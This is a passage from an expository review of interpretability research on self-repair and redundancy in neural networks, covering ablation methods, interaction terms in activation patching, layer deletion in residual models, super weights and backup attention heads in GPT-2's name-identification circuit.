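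Ahmad and colleagues criticize earlier studies of self-repair for deleting components outright, which measures only one point on an unknown curve. A test of the curve's shape needs at least three points, because any two points lie on a line. They fitted lines to the responses at three doses, and these lines predicted the responses at intermediate doses fairly well.

A backup that switches fully on or off can still produce a straight line when its output is averaged over sentences. Suppose it writes 1.2 whenever $p$ falls below a threshold and nothing otherwise, and the threshold varies evenly between 0 and 2 from one sentence to the next. At $p = 1$ the backup is on for half of the sentences, so its average output is 0.6. At any other dose in that range the average is $1.2 - 0.6p$, exactly what the linear reader writes. Ahmad and colleagues report averages over prompts at each dose, so their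 straight lines don't rule out this kind of backup. Checking for it would require dose curves for individual prompts.

The final output can also look as if something has switched on or off when nothing has. With the smaller copy of 1.2, the output of Design A stays at 2 until $p$ falls below 0.8 and then starts to drop. Measuring what the second component itself writes is safer, since for a copy this is the same at every dose.

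The dose must also cover the whole signal. In some of the models Ahmad and colleagues studied, two neurons carried most of the true-or-false signal. At low doses, disturbing both neurons changed the later components by more than the sum of the separate effects, whereas the effects of two independent linear couplings would have added exactly. They attribute the excess to the fact that when only one neuron is disturbed, the other still carries part of the signal. A weak response may therefore mean that the later component is still receiving the signal from somewhere else.

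### Freezing the components that might respond

Freezing tests whether recovery requires a later component to change. If a researcher removes $p$ and holds the second component at its value from the intact network, the copy keeps writing 2 and the output survives. The backup and the linear reader both wrote zero in the intact network, so freezing them there reduces the output to zero. Freezing thus distinguishes the copy from the other two designs but not the backup from the linear reader.

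Philosophers who study causation use the same reasoning. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, the bottle survives without her throw. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the GPT-2 name task. When the rest of the network was free to respond, replacing the outputs of the backup heads lowered the logit difference by 0.74, and replacing those of the primary name-copying heads by only 0.14. When the researchers froze other components downstream, the primary heads had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

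The experiment averaged over many random choices of components to freeze, so the researchers did not have to know in advance which ones would compensate. Freezing only one suspected backup is less informative, because other components may take over and make that backup look unimportant.

Freezing later components can hide some of the damage, because they may pass on the primary's signal as well as compensate for its loss. Suppose a third component adds $0.5p$ to the output. Freezing it keeps its contribution at 1 even after $p$ is removed. Like resample ablation, freezing can also put the network in a state that no input would produce.

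### Co-ablation and OR gates

Removing both components together lowers the output by 2, to zero, in every design. Removing them separately does not change the output in the copy design and lowers it by 0.8 in the other two. The larger drop from removing them together shows that the two components share a function but, as with Meyes and colleagues' pairs of units, does not show whether one responds to the loss of the other.

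Experiments on mice have the same ambiguity. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* reports that silencing one of two forelimb areas impaired the animals' performance less than silencing both, even when the combined silencing used weaker laser light. The researchers could not tell whether the spared area had compensated for the silenced one or the two had been redundant from the start.

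In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use logic gates to describe the problem. In an OR gate, either input is enough to produce the output, in an AND gate both are necessary, and in what they call an ADDER gate the contributions add up. Real components rarely fit these types exactly, but the gates explain why ordinary circuit searches miss redundant parts.

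Most searches use noising, which usually means resample ablation with a corrupted version of the model's input. If removing a component hardly changes the prediction, the search discards it. Removing either input to an OR gate has little effect because the other still suffices. A greedy search, which permanently removes components one at a time, therefore discards the first input but keeps the second, which has become essential. A gradient-based search may find neither, because a tiny change to either input has no effect when the output is already at its maximum.

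Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores one component to its original value. Restoring either input of an OR gate brings the output back, so the search finds both. Denoising misses AND gates instead, because restoring only one of two necessary inputs doesn't bring the output back. The table gives a numerical example of each gate, where the corrupted input sets both $p$ and $q$ to zero.

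| Arrangement | Loss from removing $p$ | Gain from restoring $p$ | Loss from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: $y = \min(p+q, 2)$, with $p = q = 2$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ADDER: $y = p + q$, with $p = q = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND: $y = \min(p, q)$, with $p = q = 2$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two methods. They assign a connection to an AND gate if only noising finds it, to an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and to an ADDER gate if both do. The two searches must be equally strict, because if one keeps weaker connections than the other, some ADDER connections will end up in the wrong group. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined alternative paths for the same function, while AND gates joined paths with different functions that were both necessary.

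Both methods miss a dormant backup, because its value in the intact network is zero and restoring that value has no effect. Testing every combination of heads soon becomes impractical, since GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 trios. Gong and colleagues avoid this search by removing a known primary group and then testing the remaining heads one at a time. As a control, they repeat the procedure with other trios of heads at a similar depth whose removal does similar damage.

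### Interaction terms in patching results

The difference between noising and denoising is itself a useful measurement. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two procedures estimate different causal quantities:

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

NIE, the natural indirect effect, is the loss from replacing a component's output in the original run. PIE, the pure indirect effect, is the gain from restoring that output in the corrupted run. INT, the interaction term, measures how much the component's effect depends on activations in the rest of the network. In the table above, INT is −2 for the OR gate, 0 for the ADDER and +2 for the AND gate.

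These terms can be large in practice. Restoring one of the three name-copying heads in GPT-2 small produced a gain of 2.575, the highest of any head. Removing it caused a loss of only 0.294, because the interaction term was −2.281. This head would rank twelfth in an ordinary ablation study.

Interaction terms can also help to distinguish B from C. Suppose that the 1.2 in each design depends on information in the sentence and would be zero on the corrupted input. Removing $p$ still lowers the output by 0.8 in both designs. Restoring it in the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 2 in Design B, since the backup stays off, but only to 0.8 in Design C, because the linear reader subtracts 1.2. The interaction term is therefore −1.2 for the backup and zero for the linear reader. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction term is zero whenever the output is an affine function (a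 linear function plus a constant) of what the component and the rest of the network write, so a small interaction term is not evidence against a linear counterweight.

A large interaction does not prove that there is a switch, however, because an interaction also appears when a component's output is linear in $p$ but the slope depends on the sentence. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved six heads step by step from their original values to the replacements, the average interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. A single threshold would have produced no interaction at first and then a bend. The result fits a sentence-dependent slope better than one common switch, although averaging could again have smoothed out thresholds that differ between sentences.

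The result also depends on the corrupted input. When that input only swapped the original's two names, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.919). With three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. A study that uses very similar pairs of sentences may therefore find little interaction because it has barely disturbed the network.

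Removing heads in groups also shows how they interact. Three of the heads that researchers call backups had about the same effect whether or not the name-copying heads were present, so their redundancy with those heads is additive and not a response to their loss. Another backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name-copying heads were removed. The label "backup" therefore covers heads that behave differently in this test.

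Joint damage can also be smaller than the sum of the separate losses. If one component passes on what another computes, removing either breaks the chain, and removing both does little further harm. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern in all 36 pairs they tested between one group of heads and the earlier heads that supply it with information. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) interprets a similar shortfall differently. In AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model, removing selected attention heads and MLP neurons together did about 24 percent less damage than the sum of the separate removals. The paper calls this redundancy between the two groups, but notes that the measurement has not been replicated. A chain would produce the same shortfall, as would an output that has little further to fall. In the three toy designs, joint damage exceeded the sum, so readers of a co-ablation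 study need to know which of these opposite results it means by "redundancy".

In an extreme case, removing more components does less harm. Ablating the 26 heads of the GPT-2 name circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit helped the model while the circuit worked, but pushed it towards the wrong name once the circuit was gone. Later components can therefore worsen the damage from an ablation as well as repair it.

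### A counterweight that is also a controller

The linear reader in Design C looks passive. It has a fixed slope, and it responds to $p$ in the same way whether or not anyone has interfered with the network. But its output can also be written as

$$1.2 - 0.6p = 0.6\,(2 - p)$$

This is a proportional controller with a reference of 2 that corrects 60 percent of the gap. The two descriptions give the same output at every dose, so no dose curve can distinguish them. Telling them apart requires evidence about where the reference comes from and what the component responds to.

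The most informative question is whether the component has independent information about the right answer. Suppose a positive output favours "Mary" and a negative one favours "John", so the primary component writes $+2$ when the right answer is "Mary" and $-2$ when it is "John". A controller's reference must change sign in the same way to be useful. A pure counterweight has no reference and only opposes the primary's output $p$ by writing $-0.6p$.

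With the pure counterweight, the intact output for a "Mary" sentence is $2 - 1.2 = 0.8$, and removing $p$ brings it to zero, so nothing favours "Mary" any more. The output falls by 0.8 although the primary contributed 2, so self-repair is again 1.2. A controller with the right reference also has a self-repair of 1.2, but it leaves an output of 1.2 in favour of the correct name. Self-repair can therefore be the same whether the network has kept the answer or lost it. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by removing the primary signal completely, on sentences with different right answers, and checking whether the later component's output still follows the answer.

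Results from the true-or-false task hint at such information. Ahmad and colleagues improved the fit of their lines by giving each component separate baselines for true and false statements. They interpret the difference between the baselines as information that reaches the component by routes other than the main signal. That information might act as a reference. But a controller's correction should also disappear when the signal is at its proper level, and most of these components oppose the verdict even in the intact model. If they are controllers, their reference is below the signal's normal strength, which would need an explanation.

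Disturbing the same quantity by a second route tests what the component reads. Suppose the primary still writes 2, but another part of the network subtracts 1 from that quantity in the residual stream. A component that responds only to the primary's output will write nothing, leaving the output at 1. A component that reads the total will respond to the gap of 1 by adding 0.6, giving 1.6. A controller of that quantity must respond to both disturbances, so failing this test counts against control. Passing it is weaker evidence, because a passive reader of the residual stream would also respond to any change in the direction it reads.

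Ahmad and colleagues ran a version of this test using a learned disturbance of the weights instead of swapping the activity of particular neurons. The same later components responded, so the response is less likely to be an artefact of swapping. But the test doesn't distinguish a controller from a counterweight, since either would produce this result.

The second route can also create an effect of its own. Researchers often disturb a signal by changing activity along a single direction within a layer. *An interpretability illusion for activation patching* describes such a change in the GPT-2 name task that strongly affected the prediction by activating a normally dormant pathway. Replacing the whole layer's output had no such effect. An apparent correction after this kind of disturbance may therefore come from a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

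A lasting disturbance would test for integral control. If an intervention subtracts 0.5 at every layer and each layer adds back 60 percent of the gap it reads, that gap settles at about 0.83, where the correction balances the disturbance. A proportional controller and a passive counterweight would both leave such a gap, whereas an integral controller would close it.

### Silencing one hemisphere or both

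Neuroscientists have used several of these tests together. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied a region of the mouse brain that holds a planned movement in memory until the animal carries it out. During this delay, the activity of neurons in both hemispheres depends on which movement is coming. The researchers silenced large parts of the region with light while recording from its neurons.

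After Li and colleagues silenced one hemisphere, the network quickly restored the activity that drives the specific planned movement. After they silenced both, its selectivity for that movement did not return. This is the same comparison as removing $p$ alone and then removing both components. They conclude that information from the intact hemisphere corrects the disturbed one.

They also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the hemispheres. Each hemisphere could still maintain the planning activity without the other, so each had its own working copy of the plan before any disturbance. But a disturbed hemisphere recovered only if the intact one could influence it. Correcting the error therefore took both redundancy, which supplied the information, and the coupling between the hemispheres, which applied it. The paper describes this arrangement as "redundancy across selectively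 coupled modules" and counts it as a hallmark of robust control systems.

The comparison with ablation is imperfect because the silencing was temporary, and the silenced tissue itself recovered its activity once the light went off. An ablated attention head stays off for the rest of the forward pass. To match the mouse study more closely, one could disturb the residual stream at one layer and check whether it returns to its usual values at later layers.

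Recovery can also depend on how the activity is disturbed. *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* describes disturbing the same cortical region indirectly, by activating cells in the cerebellum, which contributes to the region's planning activity. The activity recovered even when the researchers disturbed both sides, whereas silencing both hemispheres directly seemed to remove every source of recovery. The researchers suggest that other cortical areas may have kept track of the situation and restored the activity, and that the basal ganglia may have contributed too. This suggests that information can survive outside the region's two copies, at least under a different disturbance. Similarly, a researcher who removes a primary head and its known backup, and still finds some recovery, cannot assume that the remaining components have recomputed the answer.

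### Predictions and confounds

The table compares the results expected from a redundant copy with those expected from components that respond when another component is ablated. The expected results are the same for a controller and a passive counterweight unless the table lists them separately.

| Test | Redundant copy | Component that responds | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one component | The output survives as far as the copy is sufficient | The output partly survives, for a switch and a linear reader alike | The code removes something else; the dose differs between prompts |
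| Vary the dose | The second component's output stays constant | A switch bends at its threshold; a counterweight and a proportional controller both follow a line | Averages hide thresholds; another component still carries the signal |
| Remove one component and freeze later ones | The output survives as before | The recovery disappears | Freezing relays hides damage; unfrozen components take over |
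| Co-ablate | The joint loss exceeds the sum if either copy suffices, and equals it if the copies simply add | The joint loss exceeds the sum | Chains and outputs near their minimum reduce the joint loss; large removals do general damage |
| Restore one component in a corrupted run | The copy restores the output | A dormant backup restores nothing | The result depends on the choice of corrupted input |
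| Disturb the same variable by a second route | The second component's output stays constant | It responds if it reads that variable, whether or not it is a controller | The disturbance activates a dormant pathway |
| Remove the signal on sentences with different right answers | The copy still favours the right answer | A controller's correction follows the answer; a pure counterweight's output does not | Part of the original signal remains |
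| Repeat the disturbance at every later layer | Nothing corrects the deviation | An integral controller closes the gap; a proportional controller or counterweight only reduces it | The network has too few layers left to respond |

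## Parallel paths and duplicated features

Some redundancy may come from how engineers connect a network's layers. In residual networks and transformers, each block adds its output to its input, which a skip connection carries past the block unchanged. These connections create many routes from input to output. If the routes can substitute for one another, a network should survive the loss of a layer without any mechanism that corrects the damage.

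### Eight paths through three blocks

Take an input $y_0$ and three blocks $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, with $y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, substituted each step into the next:

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\Big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)\Big)$$

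At each block the signal can pass through or skip, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. If the blocks are linear, the expression splits into one term per path:

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1y_0 + f_2y_0 + f_3y_0 + f_2f_1y_0 + f_3f_1y_0 + f_3f_2y_0 + f_3f_2f_1y_0$$

One path skips every block, three pass through one block, three pass through two, and one passes through all three. But $f_3$ acts on the sum of everything before it, and because real blocks are nonlinear, the eight contributions can't be separated like this. The paths describe which connections exist, but they are not eight independent subnetworks.

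Deleting $f_2$ removes the four terms that contain it: one of the three one-block paths, two of the three two-block paths and the only three-block path. Deletion removes a larger share of long paths because they are more likely to contain any given block. In a network of 54 blocks, deleting one block removes half of all paths but only 9 percent of those that pass through exactly five blocks. A network without skip connections computes $f_3(f_2(f_1(y_0)))$, so it has only one path, and deleting any block damages it.

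### Deleting layers from image classifiers

Veit and his co-authors tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a residual network with 54 blocks (110 layers) and a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, and then deleted layers without retraining. Deleting any one layer reduced the VGG network's accuracy to chance. In the residual network, deleting a block had little effect, except for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where the effect was modest.

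When Veit and colleagues deleted several blocks at random, the error rose smoothly, much as it does when networks are removed from an ensemble. After losing ten blocks, the network had about a thousandth of its paths left and misclassified about 20 percent of the images, compared with about 6 percent before. After it lost twenty, performance dropped severely. Shuffling the blocks also raised the error smoothly. Training with randomly dropped layers made the network only slightly more robust, so the robustness did not depend on such training.

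They also measured which paths mattered during training. Nearly all of the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, came through paths between 5 and 17 blocks long, which make up 0.45 percent of all paths. A network trained on only 23 randomly chosen blocks at a time, and so mostly on short paths, did as well as the full one. On this account, deletion does little harm because it mainly removes long paths that contributed little.

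A shallow network can match a deep one of the same size if each block applies several functions in parallel. In *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), a 14-layer network with ten functions per block misclassified 6.42 percent of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 6.37 and 6.61 percent for two 110-layer networks. This result makes the committee interpretation more plausible, but it doesn't show that the deep networks reach their answers in the same way as the shallow one.

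### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

The experiment carries over to transformers. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) removed each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn and measured the model's perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Removing the first layer raised perplexity greatly, but removing any other layer barely raised it.

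Belrose and colleagues also compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with the direction that would most reduce the prediction error. At every layer, the two aligned at least slightly in 95 percent or more of cases, though their cosine similarity never exceeded 0.05. They take this as evidence for iterative inference, the idea that each layer slightly improves a running guess. If so, skipping a layer removes one small improvement, and the network can keep working even if no other layer duplicates it.

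In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and tested them on a million tokens of text. Except at the most sensitive positions at the two ends of the network, the altered model's top prediction matched the original's 72 to 95 percent of the time. At the lower end of that range, more than a quarter of the top predictions changed. This is a more noticeable effect than a slight rise in perplexity would suggest, since a changed prediction may raise perplexity only slightly if the new top token was already nearly as likely as the old one.

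The GPT-2 models were more robust than the Pythia models, and Lad and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which may have increased its redundancy. Each GPT-2 layer also has fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less. They could not tell which of these mattered, and the second would explain the difference without any redundancy.

Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. To see why, let $x$ be the stream before two neighbouring layers $f_1$ and $f_2$. The pair adds

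$$f_1(x) + f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big)$$

in the normal order, and

$$f_2(x) + f_1\big(x + f_2(x)\big)$$

after the swap. The two sums are equal if neither layer's output depends on what the other has written. Two layers with completely different jobs can meet this condition, so tolerance to swapping is evidence that layers work independently and not that they duplicate each other.

### Skipping, repeating and swapping layers in tabular models

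Tabular foundation models are transformers that predict a missing column of a table from labelled example rows in their input. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) skipped, repeated and swapped the layers of six such models on 49 classification tasks. Skipping an early layer generally did the most damage, while skipping a middle or late one did little or none.

Swapping layers did more harm in tabular models than in language models. The middle layers of a tabular model can therefore be easy to skip but still depend on their order. Balef and colleagues suggest that some layers adapted to one another during training, or that swapping is harder to recover from because it disturbs two layers at once.

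Repeating a layer slightly improved two of the models, as one would expect if the layer refines a running guess. The researchers then trained a small model with a single layer that runs six times. It performed almost as well as a model with six different layers, and clearly better than a model with one layer that runs once. Identical layers are therefore not necessarily redundant, because repeating the same computation can improve the answer.

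### Spare information within a layer

A single layer can also hold more information than a task needs. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the activity of randomly chosen neurons in the last layer before the output of several image classifiers. For ResNet50, which has 2,048 neurons in that layer, a probe on a random 20 percent came within 5 percent of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Different random choices gave almost the same result, so the useful information is spread across the layer.

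How much of a layer is redundant depends on the task. With ResNet50, the researchers could keep nine tenths of the full accuracy after discarding 90 percent of the neurons on CIFAR-10, but only 50 percent on a similar dataset with 100 classes and 20 percent on one with 102 kinds of flower. Networks with a narrower final layer had less redundancy.

Nanda and colleagues trained a new probe for each subset of neurons, so their experiment is not an ablation of the running network. The network's original output weights were fitted to all 2,048 neurons and might give wrong answers if most of them were ablated. The probes do show that the information survives, and a later layer would need that information to restore a missing answer.

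Lad and colleagues used probes to predict whether a word would end in the token "ing". Probes on groups of neurons did better than probes on any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model itself. These neurons must carry partly different evidence, because combining exact duplicates would not improve a probe's predictions.

### Removable units and duplicate units

Wider networks offer more room for spare parts. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, distinguish prunable units, whose removal hardly changes the output, from redundant units, whose activity is a weighted sum of the activity of others in the same layer. One property does not imply the other. Suppose a unit with activity $u$ contributes $u$ to the output through a weight of 1, and a wider network adds a second unit:

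| Second unit | Output weights | Intact output | Without the first unit | Without the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate of the first | 1 and 0 | $u$ | 0 | $u$ |
| Unrelated to the first | 1 and 0 | $u$ | 0 | $u$ |
| Duplicate of the first | 5.5 and −4.5 | $u$ | $-4.5u$ | $5.5u$ |

The added unit in the second row can be removed even though it duplicates nothing. The units in the third row are perfect duplicates, but removing either one badly distorts the output, so an ablation would make both look indispensable.

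Casper and colleagues trained several kinds of image classifier, and small networks on artificial data, at widths from a quarter to four times the standard size. In most cases, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units, redundant units or both. Changing the scale of the random starting weights shifted the balance between prunable and redundant units. The number of useful units also grew with width, but more slowly.

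### Redundant directions that pruning misses

Suppose two duplicate units with the same activation $u$ have output weights $a = b = 0.5$, so that together they contribute $(a + b)u$. Raising $a$ and lowering $b` by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, because it depends only on their sum. One of the two degrees of freedom is therefore redundant, yet setting either weight to zero halves the output. A method that removes weights one at a time would miss this redundancy.

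Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, measure redundancy in directions like these. Their term "functional degeneracy" means that many different settings of the weights, rather than different parts, produce nearly the same behaviour. For a small change $\delta$ to the trained weights, half the mean squared change in the network's outputs is approximately

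$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where the matrix $H$ records how sensitive the outputs are to each combination of weight changes. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of weights, and the researchers rank them by how strongly they affect the outputs. They then rebuild the trained weights from the top $k$ directions alone and increase $k$ until the network performs acceptably. This number is the behavioural recovery rank. For the two duplicate units it is 1, since the direction that changes $a + b$ is enough.

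The main experiment trained student networks of different widths to imitate a fixed teacher network. While the student was narrower than the teacher, each extra neuron raised the recovery rank by 10.8 directions on average. Once the student was at least as wide as the teacher, each extra neuron still added 21 parameters but raised the rank by only 1.7. Three pruning methods kept more parameters as the student widened, so they underestimated how much of the network was redundant.

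On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the recovery rank kept growing with width instead of levelling off. Matveev and colleagues tested only these two small settings, and their main comparison did not allow retraining after pruning. Refitting the output weights closed much of the gap. Ablation studies remove heads and neurons, as pruning does, so they could miss the same kind of redundancy.

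### Other reasons for surviving a deletion

A network can survive the deletion of a layer because other layers duplicate its work, because the layer did little on that input, or because later layers make up for the loss. We can't determine which by counting paths. Suppose each of three linear blocks adds a tenth of its input to that input. An input of 1 becomes 1.331, and deleting one block lowers the output by 9 percent, to 1.21. If each block instead adds an amount equal to its input, the output is 8, and deleting one block halves it. Both networks lose four of their eight paths, but the damage depends on how much the deleted block added.

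Some evidence suggests that many layers add little. Lad and colleagues found that the MLPs in the final layers of the models they studied wrote the largest vectors, and they suspect that the first and last layers are sensitive because they change the residual stream so much. *On residual network depth* (2025) recounts a similar argument from work on wide residual networks that extra layers bring only marginal benefits once a network is very deep. But Lad and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over many tokens could hide effects on particular kinds of token, so a layer that seems to add little on average may matter a great deal for a few inputs.

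Balef and colleagues tested directly for recovery in later layers. They trained a separate decoder for each layer so that they could read a prediction at every depth after skipping a layer. When they skipped middle and later layers, the prediction often got worse at first and then recovered, most clearly in TabPFN(v2). Skipping a layer that did nothing would not produce this pattern. However, they trained the decoders on intact networks, so part of the initial drop may reflect decoding errors on unfamiliar states.

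The recovery may come from the remaining layers following their usual rule rather than from a response to damage. Suppose each of six layers halves the distance between the current guess and the final answer. The intact network ends with 1/64 of the original distance, and a network that skips one layer ends with 1/32. The second network's guess is worse just after the skip but nearly as good at the end. To find out whether later layers' outputs changed, researchers would have to freeze those outputs at their values from the intact network.

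*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of removing layers from Gemma-3, a family of open language models from Google. Pruning 6.25 percent of the 27-billion-parameter model raised its perplexity from 7.45 to 9.26, and pruning 25 percent raised it to 22.41. At 37.5 percent, the 12-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose from about 10 to more than 2,000. Perplexity would rise at an increasing rate like this if the remaining layers could compensate for the removed ones, but also if the method removed the least important layers first.

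### First layers

Deleting the first layer removes as many paths as deleting any other, but it ruins most of the transformers in these experiments. Lad and colleagues found that without it, language models lost nearly all confidence and spread their predictions over many tokens. They regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors. Without the first layer, all the later layers receive a kind of input they were not trained on.

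The tabular models support this explanation. Two of the six, TabICL and LimiX-2M, tolerated the loss of early layers better than the others, and both process the table more thoroughly before it reaches the first of those layers. A first layer therefore seems hard to replace because it converts the input into a form that later layers can use, but a network can do that conversion elsewhere. In the decoder experiments, predictions generally recovered after a layer was skipped, unless it was the first.

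It is less clear whether the same holds for image classifiers. Belrose and colleagues write that Veit and colleagues also found the first layer exceptionally important, but in their 2016 paper Veit and colleagues name only the blocks that reduce resolution as exceptions.

### Super weights

The most extreme failures come from removing single parameters. Yu and colleagues found in 2025 that removing certain individual weights, called super weights, raises a language model's perplexity by orders of magnitude. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) followed up this finding in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. Most super weights lie in the MLP matrix that writes to the residual stream.

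Zeroing the super weights that Yu and colleagues had identified raised the perplexity of OLMo-7B, an open language model, from 9.59 to 42,024, and that of the smaller OLMo-1B 3,663-fold. Three other models collapsed in the same way. OLMo-7B's score on multiple-choice science questions fell less, from 73.3 to 60.5 percent, so the apparent damage depends heavily on the measure.

Removing weights from five further models had no measurable effect, and Subramanian and colleagues conclude that not all language models depend on super weights. But they chose the weights in those five models by size alone, whereas the earlier coordinates were for weights that produce unusually large activations. They may therefore have found no effect because they removed the wrong weights.

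Super weights limit both explanations of robustness. When one of the models Subramanian and colleagues tested loses its super weights, no duplicate takes over and no later layer restores normal output. They did not test Pythia, so this does not contradict the finding that Pythia 6.9B can lose almost any single layer. If a model has a super weight in a middle layer, deleting that whole layer should also ruin its output, because the deletion removes the super weight.

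The damage may also come mostly from losing a constant value that the model relies on, rather than information about the input. In OLMo-1B, nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes on all 1,000 text samples. Earlier work found that such extreme activations stay nearly constant whatever the text. If so, they are a large version of the constant offset that Wang and colleagues suspected later components rely on. Replacing a spike with its average value instead of removing it would show whether the model needs anything more than the constant.

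## Backup heads that take over after an ablation

After some ablations, the surviving components change their outputs. When Wang and colleagues removed the three name-copying heads from GPT-2 small, other attention heads contributed more to the right name than in the intact network. Later experiments tested which heads respond, how gradually they respond, and how much of the recovery depends on them.

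### How GPT-2 small finds the name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Each attention head gives the tokens so far weights that add up to 1, and copies information from the tokens it weights most. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to find the heads that pick out "Mary". They label heads by layer and position, both counted from 0, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

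At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and others to the word after it, "went". Both kinds record that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads (S for "subject"), copy this record to the final word, "to", where the model makes its prediction. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, then attend from "to" back to the names. The record steers them away from "John", so they put an average of 59 percent of their attention on "Mary" and copy that name into the output.

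To test the role of the record, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. The result was close to

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$$

where each $s$ is 1 if that part of the record is original and −1 if it is reversed. Reversing both parts turned a logit difference of 3.55 in favour of the right name into one of 3.16 in favour of the wrong one. The record is in the residual stream before the name movers run, so removing them leaves it there for other heads to use.

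Wang and colleagues found the name movers with a method they call path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence about three unrelated people, and let the change affect the prediction directly but not through other heads. They then simulated each name mover attending only to one name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in more than 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

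The same search found two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which also attend to the right answer, "Mary", but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the training penalty for confident mistakes.

### The search for backups

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers to check whether they had missed any copies. When the model kept working, they repeated the path patching in the damaged network and found other heads now writing the name to the output. Many of these had already pushed slightly towards the right name before the ablation. The negative heads now pushed less strongly against the right name, and head 10.7 even began to push towards it.

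They labelled eight of the contributing heads as backups. They kept only heads with an effect above 2 percent and no other role in the circuit, and they acknowledge that this selection was partly arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers in the intact network.

| Backup head | Behaviour in the intact network | Name movers in earlier layers |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Resembles a name mover | None |
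| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" | None |
| 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Resemble name movers | 9.6 and 9.9 |
| 10.2 | Attends to both names equally and copies both | 9.6 and 9.9 |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and copies it | All three |
| 11.9 | Attends to both names equally and copies both | All three |

The last column follows from the architecture and limits what "backup" can mean. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so 9.0 and 9.7 receive the same input and write the same output whether or not the name movers are ablated. If their measured contribution to the logits grows, the final normalisation step must have scaled it up. At most six of the eight backups can respond to the ablation, and only 11.2 and 11.9 can respond to the loss of all three name movers. This may partly explain why Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that some backups had about the same effect with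 the name movers present or absent.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied compensation between whole layers instead of individual heads. They named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They tested a 32-layer Chinchilla model on factual prompts from the Counterfact dataset. For each resample ablation, they took replacement outputs from 15 other prompts, because the result varied a lot between replacements.

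In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more. Late MLPs lower the top token's logit, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. The 70 percent recovery at the middle layers came partly from increases like the one in layer 20 and partly from reduced erasure.

The balance between other attention layers and the MLPs depended on depth. Changes in other attention layers played a considerably larger part after ablations in early layers. By layer 22 the MLPs' response predicted the compensation better, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from reduced erasure, with hardly any other attention layer taking over. Yet layer 23 is where compensation tracked the damage most closely, with a straight line explaining 92 percent of the variance.

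McGrath and colleagues illustrate self-repair with a toy function. A component should write $x = u$, and a later component writes

$$f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

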